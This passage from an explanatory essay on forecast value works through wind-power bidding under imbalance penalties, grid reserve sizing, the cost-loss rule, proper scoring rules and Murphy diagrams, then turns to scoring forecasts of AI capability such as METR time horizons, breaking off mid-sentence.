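Meanwhile, the trader's imbalances rose from 47.41% to 61.48% of the energy produced, and shortfalls grew to about three times the surpluses. By the usual standard that deliveries should match the schedule, the trader did worse. The grid operator has to deal with the imbalance, although some of it may offset other people's errors. Zugno and colleagues point out that market authorities want bids to reflect expected production and might treat a large departure as an attempt to exploit the market. A bid that maximises revenue is a decision, and it will mislead anyone who reads it as the owner's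 honest forecast.

### When the penalties are not known

The simulated trader knew the average penalties in advance. A real trader in 2002 would have had to estimate them, and the table of Dutch prices shows how costly a wrong estimate could be. Suppose the owner of the 21 MW farm had used the first quarter's level of 0.98 in the third quarter. With the forecaster's density for noon, the owner would have bid 20.0 MWh and faced an expected penalty of about 85 euros. The expected penalty would have been about 34 euros with the best bid, and only 12 cents more with a bid equal to the mean.

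Zugno and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using forecasts of the penalties for a wind producer in eastern Denmark over ten months of 2008. Compared with bidding the point forecast, the quantile rule cut the cost of imbalance by 11%. Net revenue rose by only about 0.5%, because penalties were small relative to the producer's income. Both figures overstate the benefit because, for lack of other data, the researchers used predictions of the system's direction made one hour ahead, which a trader bidding the day before couldn't have had.

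The supposedly optimal rule was not the best one the researchers tried. When the forecasts strongly favoured one direction, it produced bids close to zero or full capacity, which led to large losses if the predicted direction was wrong. The researchers also tried restricting the rule by keeping the bid within 10% or 20% of the point forecast, or the quantile level within 0.1 or 0.2 of the point forecast's own level. These restricted bids cut imbalance costs by 13% to 24% and kept total imbalance between 488 and 529 hours' worth of full production, compared with 485 for the point forecast and 1,272 for the unrestricted rule.

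The derivation is valid, but it assumes that the densities and expected penalties are correct, and in practice both contain errors. Limiting the bid reduces the cost of those errors, so the formula's raw output can understate what a forecast is worth to a more careful user.

### A producer too small to move prices

The derivation also treats the producer as a price-taker, whose bids don't affect prices. *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers* (Pinson, 2022) splits this into two assumptions, that the farm's output is independent of which direction the market penalises and that neither depends on the bid.

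The assumption that penalties are independent of a farm's output can fail even for a tiny farm. If the wind drops across a whole region, many farms fall short at once, and the system is likely to be short of power too. That makes the shortfall penalty higher than usual just when the farm has to pay it, so the average penalty understates what the farm pays in these cases. Pinson considers independence reasonable because many things besides wind affect a power system's balance, but Zugno and colleagues caution that the weather could drive both output and penalties in a relatively small system.

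The second assumption, that a producer's bids don't affect the market, fails for large producers and may fail for small ones if enough of them bid the same way. Zugno and colleagues warn that a rule that helps one producer might stop being optimal, and could destabilise the system, if it became common practice. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025) drops the assumption, but *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) still derives quantile bids for price-takers under two-price settlement.

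That kind of settlement has itself become less common. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, note that most research assumes two prices, although one-price settlement now prevails in Europe. Under one-price settlement, the owner buys and sells every imbalance at the same balancing price *B*, which may be higher or lower than the day-ahead price. Revenue is *Pb* + *B*(*Y* − *b*), and its expected value is

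(E[*P*] − E[*B*])*b* + E[*BY*].

For a price-taker this is linear in *b*, so the best bid is at one end of the range. It is the farm's full capacity if the day-ahead price is likely to be higher than the balancing price on average, and zero otherwise. A trader who cares only about expected revenue therefore gains nothing from even a perfect density forecast of the farm's output, except insofar as it helps to predict prices. A change in the market rules can thus eliminate a forecast's value without changing its quality.

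Bruninx and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing bid on Belgian market data for the first half of 2024, with production data from an offshore wind farm. When they held balancing prices at their historical values, larger gambles earned more. They then used the actual offers of balancing energy to calculate how the farm's own imbalance would have changed the price, and the all-or-nothing bid lost a substantial amount. It lost money because the farm is large relative to the system's imbalance. Offshore farms in Belgium have capacities above 100 MW, while the whole system's imbalance was within 100 MW of zero almost 58% of the time. A farm that correctly bet on a shortage could therefore turn it into a surplus and lose money on the bet.

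A milder version of the strategy, which limited the expected squared imbalance, still earned more than bidding the point forecast. To apply the limit, a trader needs the mean and variance of the farm's output, so the wind forecast regains some of its value once the trader cares about risk. The strategies used observed prices instead of price forecasts, so the profits are an upper bound.

Prices can also affect the output that forecasters try to predict. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, report that the Hornsea 1 wind farm in the North Sea stopped generating for seven hours on 23 March 2024 because wholesale prices were negative. None of the competitors predicted it. Negative prices affected 37 hours of the three-month competition, too few to invalidate the basic approach, but a forecaster who looked only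 at the weather would have got those hours wrong.

### Bidding for the worst case

A trader who distrusts the forecasts can choose the bid that limits losses if the forecasts are wrong. Pinson's 2022 paper derives this bid separately for a trader who distrusts the wind forecast and one who distrusts the penalty forecast.

Suppose first that the owner of the 21 MW farm trusts the average Dutch penalties for 2002 but not the wind forecast. The worst possible shortfall occurs if output is zero, and costs *π*₋*b*. The worst possible surplus occurs at full output, and costs *π*₊(21 − *b*). Raising the bid makes the first worse and the second better, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

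*b* = 21 × *π*₊ / (*π*₊ + *π*₋) ≈ 15.3 MWh.

The ratio is the same as before, but it is now a share of the farm's capacity instead of a quantile level. At these penalties, the owner can lose at most about 62 euros in the hour with the worst-case bid, compared with 87 euros with the quantile bid of 13.0 MWh. If the forecaster's density is right, the worst-case bid has an expected penalty of 27.85 euros, about 9% above the lowest available.

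That price looks modest only because this forecast is vague. At these penalties, the worst-case bid is 15.3 MWh whatever the weather. If the forecaster is nearly certain of a calm day with output below 2 MW, the owner still sells 15.3 MWh and pays for a shortfall of more than 13 MWh. The owner gets the guarantee by ignoring the forecast, and so gains nothing from having one.

Suppose the owner trusts the wind forecast but has no idea how the penalties will divide between surplus and shortfall. Pinson shows that the best protection is to bid the mean. At that bid, the expected surplus and expected shortfall are both 2.04 MWh, so the expected penalty depends only on the sum of the two penalties per MWh. It is 30.47 euros at the Dutch averages and would be the same if the surplus and shortfall penalties were swapped. The quantile bid of 13.0 MWh costs 25.57 euros when the owner is right about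 the penalties, but would cost about 49 euros after such a swap.

The mean is easier to defend than its critics usually allow, because it is a sensible bid for a trader who doesn't know which direction of forecast error will cost more. Knowing the loss function is therefore worth money in itself, and a trader who doesn't know it loses much of the advantage of a density forecast over a mean.

Pinson's method also lets a trader partly distrust the forecasts, by considering only distributions or penalties within some distance of the forecast ones. In a test on French data over 600 days, the ordinary quantile bid earned 29.25 euros per MWh, compared with 31.63 for a perfect forecast. Bids made this way earned between 29.34 and 29.36. The gain closed less than 5% of the gap to a perfect forecast, though Pinson calculates that 11 extra cents per MWh would bring a 100 MW wind farm almost 40,000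 euros a year.

### What the grid operator needs instead

The operator who sets aside reserve capacity faces the same weather as the trader but must plan for the shortfall *D* of the whole system, which depends on demand and breakdowns as well as wind. If these sources of error are independent, the operator can calculate the distribution of their sum from their separate distributions by convolution.

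Pinson leaves the operator's cost function general. In the simplest version, the operator pays *c* for each megawatt of reserve and loses *ℓ* for each megawatt of shortage that the reserve fails to cover. With a reserve of *q*, the expected cost is

*cq* + *ℓ* E[max(*D* − *q*, 0)].

One more megawatt of reserve costs *c* for certain and saves *ℓ* if the shortfall exceeds *q*. The operator should therefore keep adding reserve until

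Pr(*D* > *q*) = *c*/*ℓ*,

which makes the best *q* the 1 − *c*/*ℓ* quantile of the system's shortfall. Reserve for lowering production in case of a surplus is a separate calculation with its own costs.

Suppose reserve costs 10 euros per megawatt for the hour and a megawatt of uncovered shortage costs 1,000. The operator then needs the 0.99 quantile of *D*. Assume also that breakdowns are negligible, and that errors in demand and wind are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 300 and 400 MW. The combined error has a standard deviation of 500 MW, because the variances add, and its 0.99 quantile is about 1,163 MW. Adding the two errors' separate 0.99 quantiles would give 1,628 MW, which is 465 MW too much because large errors in demand and wind rarely coincide.

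No fixed quantile of the wind forecast would give the right reserve either. A reserve of 1,163 MW happens to match the 0.998 quantile of the wind error alone. But with the same wind forecast and costs, if demand became harder to predict and its standard deviation doubled to 600 MW, the operator would need 1,677 MW, which is beyond the 0.9999 quantile of the wind error. To choose a single "cautious" wind figure for the operator, a forecaster would also need to know about demand and breakdowns. If the forecaster sends a density instead, the operator can combine it with the uncertainty in demand and breakdowns.

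The operator has this freedom but depends on the far end of the distribution. Wind and demand errors may not be normally distributed, and an assumption about their shape that makes little difference to a trader bidding the 0.73 quantile can make a large difference at 0.99. A forecast might therefore be good enough for the trader but still far from reliable enough for the operator.

### Protecting against a yes-or-no event

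So far the trader and the operator have been choosing amounts, but sometimes the choice is whether to act at all. Suppose the operator can start a backup power station today in case of a shortage at noon tomorrow. Starting it costs *C*. If there is a shortage and the station isn't running, the operator loses *L*.

| | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Start the station | *C* | *C* |
| Don't start it | *L* | 0 |

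If *p* is the probability of a shortage, starting the station costs *C* either way, while not starting it has an expected cost of *pL*. The operator should start it when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

This is the cost-loss rule, and *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. If starting the station costs 2,000 euros and a shortage costs 40,000, the operator should start it whenever the probability of a shortage is above 5%.

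Protection often prevents only part of the damage. Let *M* be the total loss without protection and *L* the part that protection prevents. The expected cost is *C* + *p*(*M* − *L*) with protection and *pM* without it. *M* cancels out of the comparison, so protection is still worthwhile only when *p* > *C*/*L*. Even an enormous possible loss therefore doesn't by itself justify protection that would barely reduce it.

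The same rule applies to each additional unit in the earlier decisions. An extra megawatt of reserve costs *c* and prevents a loss of *ℓ* if it is needed, so it is worth holding while the probability of needing it is above *c*/*ℓ*. For the trader, selling one more megawatt-hour is like paying *π*₋ for certain and getting back *π*₊ + *π*₋ if output is high enough. The sale is worthwhile while the probability of high enough output is above *π*₋/(*π*₊ + *π*₋), which gives the same quantile as the newsvendor calculation.

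The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so it suits a user who can absorb any single loss. It applies to any choice of this form, including, in principle, whether to release an AI model. The forecaster supplies *p*, and the user supplies *C* and *L*.

The value of the forecast still depends on who uses it. Suppose shortages threaten on 3% of days, and a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 21% on one day in ten and 1% on the rest. Without the forecast, the operator in the example would never start the station, since 3% is below the 5% threshold, and would lose 1,200 euros a day on average. With the forecast, the operator starts it only on the 21% days. That costs 200 euros a day on average, and the remaining shortages cost another 360, so the forecast is worth 640 euros a day. The same forecast would be worth nothing if starting the station cost 20,000 euros or 200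 euros, because the operator would never start it in the first case and would start it every day in the second, regardless of the forecast.

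## When a better score means a better decision

A user who wants to save money will usually pick the forecaster with the better score. Whether this saves money depends on how closely the score matches the user's costs, and for some users the score is those costs in different units.

### A user's costs as a score

Suppose the owner of the 21 MW farm faces the average Dutch penalties for 2002, bids 13.0 MWh, the 0.73 quantile of the forecast, and produces 12 MWh. The shortfall of 1 MWh costs 4.03 euros. The quantile score for that forecast and outcome is (13 − 12)(1 − 0.73), or about 0.27. Multiplying the score by the sum of the two penalties, 14.96 euros, gives the same 4.03 euros.

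The derivation of the best bid implies that the same relation holds at any level of output. A trader with fixed penalties can therefore compare forecasters by their average scores for the one quantile those penalties determine, and the forecaster with the lower average would have earned the trader more money. If the penalties change from hour to hour, the relevant quantile changes too, and the trader has to weight each hour's score by that hour's total penalty.

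*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) shows that this also holds for a user who buys protection by the unit, as the grid operator buys reserve. With perfect foresight, the user would pay less than when relying on the long-run distribution of outcomes. The share of that saving the forecast achieves equals its skill score for the user's quantile.

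For a yes-or-no event, let *θ* be the user's cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*. Compared with someone who has perfect foresight, the user wastes *C* by protecting when nothing happens, and loses an extra *L* − *C* when the event finds them unprotected. Dividing by *L* gives a score for each case:

*S*θ = *θ* if the user protects and there is no event,

*S*θ = 1 − *θ* if the user doesn't protect and there is an event,

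*S*θ = 0 otherwise.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this an elementary score. It is proper, because a user who follows the cost-loss rule can't expect to do better with any probability other than the correct one. But it isn't strictly proper, because reports of 0.06 and 0.90 lead a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 to the same action and so get the same score.

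The idea extends to decisions with many options. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, explain that any bounded cost function yields a proper score. The evaluator finds the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, then records what that action would have cost given the actual outcome. A user who can write down their costs therefore doesn't need the Brier score or the CRPS to choose a forecaster. General-purpose scores are for evaluators who don't know the costs or who serve many users.

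### The users behind a general score

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* and the event doesn't happen. Every user with a ratio below *r* has protected for nothing and wasted *θ*. Adding up this waste over all ratios from 0 to *r* gives *r*²/2. If the event does happen, every user with a ratio above *r* is unprotected, and adding up 1 − *θ* from *r* to 1 gives (1 − *r*)²/2. These are half the two possible Brier scores, so

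Brier score = 2 ∫ *S*θ d*θ*,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Ehm and colleagues credit this result to earlier work, including a 1989 paper by the statistician Mark Schervish. It means that the Brier score is twice the average loss in an imagined population where everyone has the same *L* and every cost-loss ratio is equally common.

Other proper scores for yes-or-no events correspond to other populations of users. The logarithmic score weights each ratio by 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), so it gives a user with a ratio of 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as one with a ratio of 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, suggest that this weighting may be desirable when one type of error is far worse than the other. The weighting also explains why the logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily, since users with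 extreme ratios rely on probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The CRPS averages the quantile score over all levels, which amounts to assuming that all traders have the same total penalty and that every quantile level is equally common among them. Real users are seldom spread this evenly. The Dutch trader needed the 0.89 quantile in the second quarter of 2002, and the grid operator in the earlier example needs the 0.99 quantile every hour. A forecaster could improve their CRPS considerably by getting better between the 0.2 and 0.6 quantiles without helping either user.

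### Two calibrated forecasters, two users

An invented example shows how a forecaster with a better average score can be worse for a particular user. There are 1,000 cases in four groups of 250, and the true probability of the event differs between groups. Each of two forecasters can tell some of the groups apart but not others.

| Group | True probability | Forecaster A reports | Forecaster B reports |
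|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, so a reliability diagram would show no fault in either. The event happens in 5% of the cases to which A assigns 0.05, because that is the average of 0.01 and 0.09, and in half of the cases to which B assigns 0.50.

The next table gives each forecaster's expected Brier score and the expected total costs of two users, who both lose 100 if the event happens when they are unprotected. Protection costs one user 3 and the other 50. In the last column, the users know only that the event happens in 27.5% of cases.

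| | With A | With B | With the overall frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| Total cost, protection at 3 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Total cost, protection at 50 | 22,500 | 27,500 | 27,500 |

The user who pays 3 should protect whenever the probability is above 0.03. All of A's reports are above that, so this user protects in all 1,000 cases and pays 3,000, just as they would have without a forecast. With B's reports, they leave the first group unprotected, where they expect to lose 250, and pay 2,250 to protect the other three groups, for an expected total of 2,500.

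For the user who pays 50, the threshold is 0.50. With A, this user can identify the 250 cases where protection is worthwhile. B's highest report is 0.50, where protecting and not protecting cost the same on average, so B can't save this user anything.

Forecaster A has a better Brier score than B, but A is worthless to the first user and B is worthless to the second, so neither forecaster is the better choice for both users.

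### Plotting the score user by user

An evaluator can plot the results for each imagined user instead of averaging over them. Ehm and colleagues call this a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s. For a yes-or-no event, each forecaster has a line showing the average elementary score plotted against the cost-loss ratio. Lower is better, and the area under the line is half the Brier score.

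In the example, the lines for A and B coincide over most of the range. B's line is lower between ratios of 0.01 and 0.09, and the gap is widest at 0.05, where B saves the user 1,000 over the 1,000 cases if the loss is 100. A's line is lower between 0.30 and 0.70, and the gap is widest at 0.50, where A saves the user 5,000. The area of A's advantage is 25 times the area of B's, so A has the better Brier score. The logarithmic score gives more weight to low ratios, which reduces A's advantage to about four times B's, but A still scores better.

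If one forecaster's line is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second, which means it is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. A forecaster who could distinguish all four groups in the example, and reported their true probabilities, would dominate both A and B. More generally, Ehm and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasters make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one dominates. A and B each know something that the other doesn't, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

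Real forecasters also tend to have different information and use it imperfectly, so we often can't expect one to dominate another. Ehm and colleagues examined artificial data imitating ten members of the public who gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest score over a wide range of cost-loss ratios, but four others were the best choice for some users.

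The same researchers provide a clearer example. They compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Both gave probabilities that the United States was in recession, over 186 quarters. The survey had the lower score at every cost-loss ratio, but the difference was statistically clear only at low ratios. The case for the survey is therefore strongest for users who would take precautions at a small risk of recession.

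As that result suggests, a Murphy diagram needs a lot of data. The comparison at each user's threshold depends mainly on the cases where the forecasts fall on different sides of it, and there may be few of these. In a comparison of inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, the lines for professional forecasters and for a survey of consumers crossed prominently, but the confidence bands for the difference included zero everywhere. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which applies Murphy diagrams to insurance premiums, also warns that noise in the outcomes contaminates the diagrams. A crossing may therefore be due to chance, and a small gap at a user's own threshold is a poor reason to switch forecasters.

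An evaluator who knows roughly who the users are can average over a limited range of cost-loss ratios. Assel and colleagues, who are medical statisticians, argued in 2017 that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to ratios that no doctor would consider plausible. In response, Flores and colleagues developed versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that limit the range. If the plausible ratios in the invented example ran from 0.05 to 0.20, B would have the better score, because within that range the two forecasters differ only between 0.05 and 0.09. Limiting the range means deciding which users count, but so does using the ordinary Brier score, which counts them all equally.

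Doctors more often use decision curves, which plot the net benefit of a prediction model at different thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares them with Brier curves, which, like Murphy diagrams, plot the loss at each ratio. At any single threshold, the same model is best under both methods.

### Evidence from wind and weather forecasts

The mathematics shows that scores and value can diverge, but not how often they do in practice. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* measured both for the same forecasts. The researchers converted single-valued forecasts from three European research centres into probability densities, using the same method for each set. The densities were similar in quality, and the simulated trader earned similar amounts with each. The set with the best calibration and the best overall score also earned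 the most. Of the other two, one was better calibrated and the other was sharper, and they earned almost the same amount.

Switching from point bids to quantile bids gained 5 to 6 percentage points and mattered more than the choice of centre. Revenue also differed less between centres with quantile bids than with point bids.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who chooses a forecaster by score, but three forecasters at one wind farm over one year can't establish a general relationship. If score and revenue were unrelated, the forecaster with the best score would still bring in the most revenue a third of the time. The two measures also covered different forecasts. The researchers calculated the scores from 8,760 forecasts, each reaching 43 hours ahead, while the trader used only hours 14 to 38 of the 365 forecasts issued at 10:00 each day. Since the ranking of the three sets changed with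 the lead time, a score limited to those hours would have been more relevant to the trader.

Choosing by score works much less well in an example from Messner and colleagues. A hypothetical wind-farm owner wants to maintain turbines, which requires an hour with no production or very light wind. Messner and colleagues compared the model they had fitted to absolute error with a much cruder method, which predicted a suitable hour whenever the weather forecast gave a wind speed below 3 metres per second.

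| | Model fitted to absolute error | Weather forecast below 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable hours found | 1 | 206 |
| Suitable hours missed | 593 | 388 |
| False alarms | 3 | 305 |
| Unsuitable hours correctly ruled out | 6,192 | 5,890 |
| Correct calls in total | 6,193 | 6,096 |

The more advanced model was right more often, but it identified only one of the 594 suitable hours. Its forecasts are medians, and a median is zero only if the probability of zero output is at least 50%. Such hours are rare, so the model predicted zero in only four of 6,789 hours.

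The better choice still depends on the owner's costs. The crude method finds 205 more suitable hours than the advanced model but raises 302 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a suitable hour costs more than about one and a half times as much as a false alarm. Messner and colleagues expect this to be true in most practical applications, but some owners might disagree if each false alarm meant sending a crew out to sea for nothing.

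Accuracy, the share of calls that are correct, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Flores and colleagues show that it measures the loss of a single imagined user with a cost-loss ratio of one half. It is still very common in machine learning. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or the logarithmic score.

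The maintenance example is a stronger argument against single-valued forecasts than against scoring. If the owner had received the probability that output would be zero in each hour, they could have sent a crew whenever it was above, say, 30%. With only the single number, they were limited to a cut-off of 50%.

Density forecasts don't remove the problem entirely, though. Raeth and Ludwig used data for 2021 to compare two systems that forecast weather probabilities up to 15 days ahead: the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. At 15 days, the two had similar CRPS values for temperature. The researchers simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. They varied the temperature at which the plants die from −4 to 4°C, as well as the relative cost of protecting crops needlessly and failing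 to protect them when needed. Compared with the physics-based system, the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy plants but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive plants.

The same two systems led to only slightly different costs for wind-farm owners who have to promise an amount of power in advance. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that this is because the owners' decisions depend on the whole range of possible outputs, so their costs resemble the CRPS more closely than a farmer's do. If so, a general score may be a better guide for choosing an amount than for making a yes-or-no decision at a single threshold. The evidence is thin, because Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions and had to invent their own. They also checked each system against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may account for part of the difference.

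### Training on the user's costs

If general scores can favour the wrong forecast, one solution is to fit the model directly to the user's costs. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets*, call this value-oriented forecasting and contrast it with quality-oriented forecasting, which minimises a general measure such as squared error. For a trader with fixed penalties, the approach adds nothing new, because minimising the expected penalty is the same as fitting a quantile. It differs more from existing methods when the costs come from a complicated decision, such as which power stations to run across a network with limited connections.

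Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, tested it on such a decision, using public data from European grids. Manoharan trained one neural network to minimise the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several locations at once, and another of the same kind to minimise the cost of running the simulated grid. On a German grid with four zones, the network trained on cost reduced costs by 2.82%, even though its energy score was 18.5% worse. On a grid of nine countries, the saving was 3.31%. It rose to 5.19% when renewable power doubled, and fell to 2.76% when the price of a shortage doubled instead.

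*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) likewise found that forecasts trained on operating cost can have larger percentage errors and still lead to lower costs.

Some of Manoharan's saving may not come from better forecasting. In both versions, the operator planned on the network's mean minus one standard deviation in each zone, regardless of the costs. For a normal distribution, this is roughly the 0.16 quantile. The version trained on cost could learn to shift its mean and standard deviation until this fixed rule produced a cheap schedule, while training on the energy score did not reward such shifts. An operator who received ordinary densities and chose the quantile to suit the costs might have achieved part of the same saving. If the densities were exactly right and the operator used them optimally, value-oriented training could not add any further saving.

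Manoharan also combined the two aims by adding the energy score to the cost with increasing weight. The energy score improved by 12%, while the average operating cost changed by less than 0.1%. Manoharan takes this as evidence that statistical accuracy and operating cost are largely unrelated in this kind of decision. But it also suggests that a forecaster could make a value-oriented forecast considerably more accurate, and so probably more useful to other people, without raising the original user's operating cost much. The result comes from a single training run on the smaller grid, so it needs repeating.

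The main drawback of value-oriented forecasting is that the forecast serves one user. Suppose a forecaster in the invented example trained a model entirely on the costs of the user who pays 3 for protection. The model would only have to separate the first group, where protection isn't worthwhile, from the other three. It would serve that user as well as forecaster B does, with a total cost of 2,500. The user who pays 50 would learn only whether a case belonged to the first group or to the rest, where the event happens 36% of the time. Because 36% is below their threshold of 50%, they would never protect and would gain nothing from the forecast, even though the event has a probability of 0.70 in one group.

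The users of a shared forecast can therefore have conflicting interests. Wen and Pinson consider several wind producers who sell through one portfolio manager and have to agree on a single set of forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts to minimise total error can leave some producers worse off, even if costs fall overall. Wen and Pinson therefore treat the adjustment as a bargaining problem in which no producer may lose on average, and in their experiments every producer's profit increased. Their method requires knowing how each producer makes or loses money, which the rules of an electricity market make unusually easy.

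A value-oriented forecast is also no longer a statement of what the forecaster expects. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025), a paper on choosing which power stations to start up, describes such forecasts as biased in a way that improves the decision. This is reasonable if the number goes straight into the operator's software. But it will mislead anyone else who reads it as an estimate of tomorrow's wind, and an outsider who finds that the forecasts are usually too low can't tell whether the forecaster was careless or lowered them deliberately to suit the operator's costs.

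The forecaster must also redo the work when the costs change. Muñoz, Pinson and Kazempour (2022) developed a method that learns a wind producer's bids directly from past output and penalties, without forecasting either. Because market conditions drift, the method adjusts its bidding rule each time new data arrive, and they tested it on more than five years of Danish data. Constant updating works for a trader who sees new penalties every hour, but it would be little help to someone whose costs change suddenly or who rarely finds out what a mistake cost. A trader with a density forecast can respond to new penalties just by reading off a different quantile.

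## Can AI capability and risk forecasts be scored?

Every method so far for judging a forecaster, whether by a general score or by one user's costs, needs a record of outcomes. Wind forecasters get a new outcome at least every hour, but AI forecasters may wait years for one or never get it, depending on what they forecast.

A forecaster may predict a future model's result on a test. Once someone runs the test, people can check the forecast against the actual result. An evaluator may instead estimate an existing model's underlying ability, meaning how well it would do across a wide range of tasks if someone got its best performance. Test results are evidence about that ability, but nobody observes it directly. A developer may also estimate the probability of serious harm after a model's release. Such harm is rare, and if the developer withholds the model, nobody finds out whether it would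 have happened.

A release decision rests mainly on estimates of ability and harm, but the track records that exist are mostly for predictions of test results.

### Predictions of test results

Many of these predictions concern a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. The 80% horizon uses tasks that the model succeeds at in 80% of attempts, so it is shorter. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a human would.

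The table compares some forecasts from 2025 and 2026 with what happened. Both forecasts for 2025 come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and readers checked them in the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. One concerns SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The forecast of the 80% horizon for 2026 came from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Blockchain.News, in *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits its authors' own forecast for tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked back on the forecast in the last row after less than two months. Its result comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now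 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's November figures.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench score, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 25 minutes in August 2025 (GPT-5); 3 h 6 min in May 2026 (Claude Mythos) |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 4 hours | 3 h 6 min by late May (Claude Mythos) |
| 50% horizon without written reasoning | Above 7 minutes by 2028 | Between 8 minutes and 1 hour in 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
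| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 | About a work week in November (GPT-6 Astra) |

The forecasts for 2025 were too high and the later ones were too low. Less formal predictions show the same pattern. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been "reasonably compelling" arguments that the 50% horizon might have reached 8 hours by then. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. These arguments can't be scored, though, because "reasonably compelling" doesn't specify a probability.

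Except for Cotra's, the forecasts in the table are single values or narrow ranges, so an evaluator can calculate an error but can't tell whether the forecaster thought the actual result was likely. The five rows also provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would, because anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve in 2026 was likely to be too low on every measure. A ranking of three wind models based on 200 hours of forecasts could be wrong, so a handful of related AI forecasts can't show who forecasts well.

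Cotra's forecast can be scored because it gave three quantiles. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 0.2 quantile of 15 and a 0.8 quantile of 40. By March this seemed much too low to Cotra, who now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. If the November result of "about a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it equals the January forecast's 0.8 quantile. It is 16 hours above the January median and 60 hours below a revised forecast of 100. The January forecast may therefore turn out better than Cotra thought in March, although a few weeks of 2026 remain. Its median will stay closer than 100 unless the final figure is above 62 hours.

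A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the final figure very precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that prompted Cotra's revision, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was about 12 times the bottom. Cotra's quantiles cover only the middle 60% of possibilities, but if we stretch them to 95%, assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the top is about 10 times the bottom. The measurement was therefore about as uncertain as the forecast, whereas a wind farm's meter is more precise than the forecasts it is used to score.

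Forecasters can avoid this problem by agreeing to predict METR's published estimate instead of the underlying ability, but they then also have to predict METR's choices. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against treating the published figures as a complete record of the most capable models, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. METR has also changed its tasks, so a forecast made with one set of tasks in mind may have to be scored using another.

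The choice of measurement can matter more than the forecast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style 80% horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability. But the tasks in METR's suite are also tidier than real work, and a forecaster could be nearly right about how AI performs on them while being wrong by a large factor about how it performs in the workplace.

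### How METR estimates a time horizon

Evaluators have to infer what an existing model can do from a limited number of tasks. In March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a human a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

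METR set out the next step in a note that March. For a task that takes a human time *t*, the model's probability of success is

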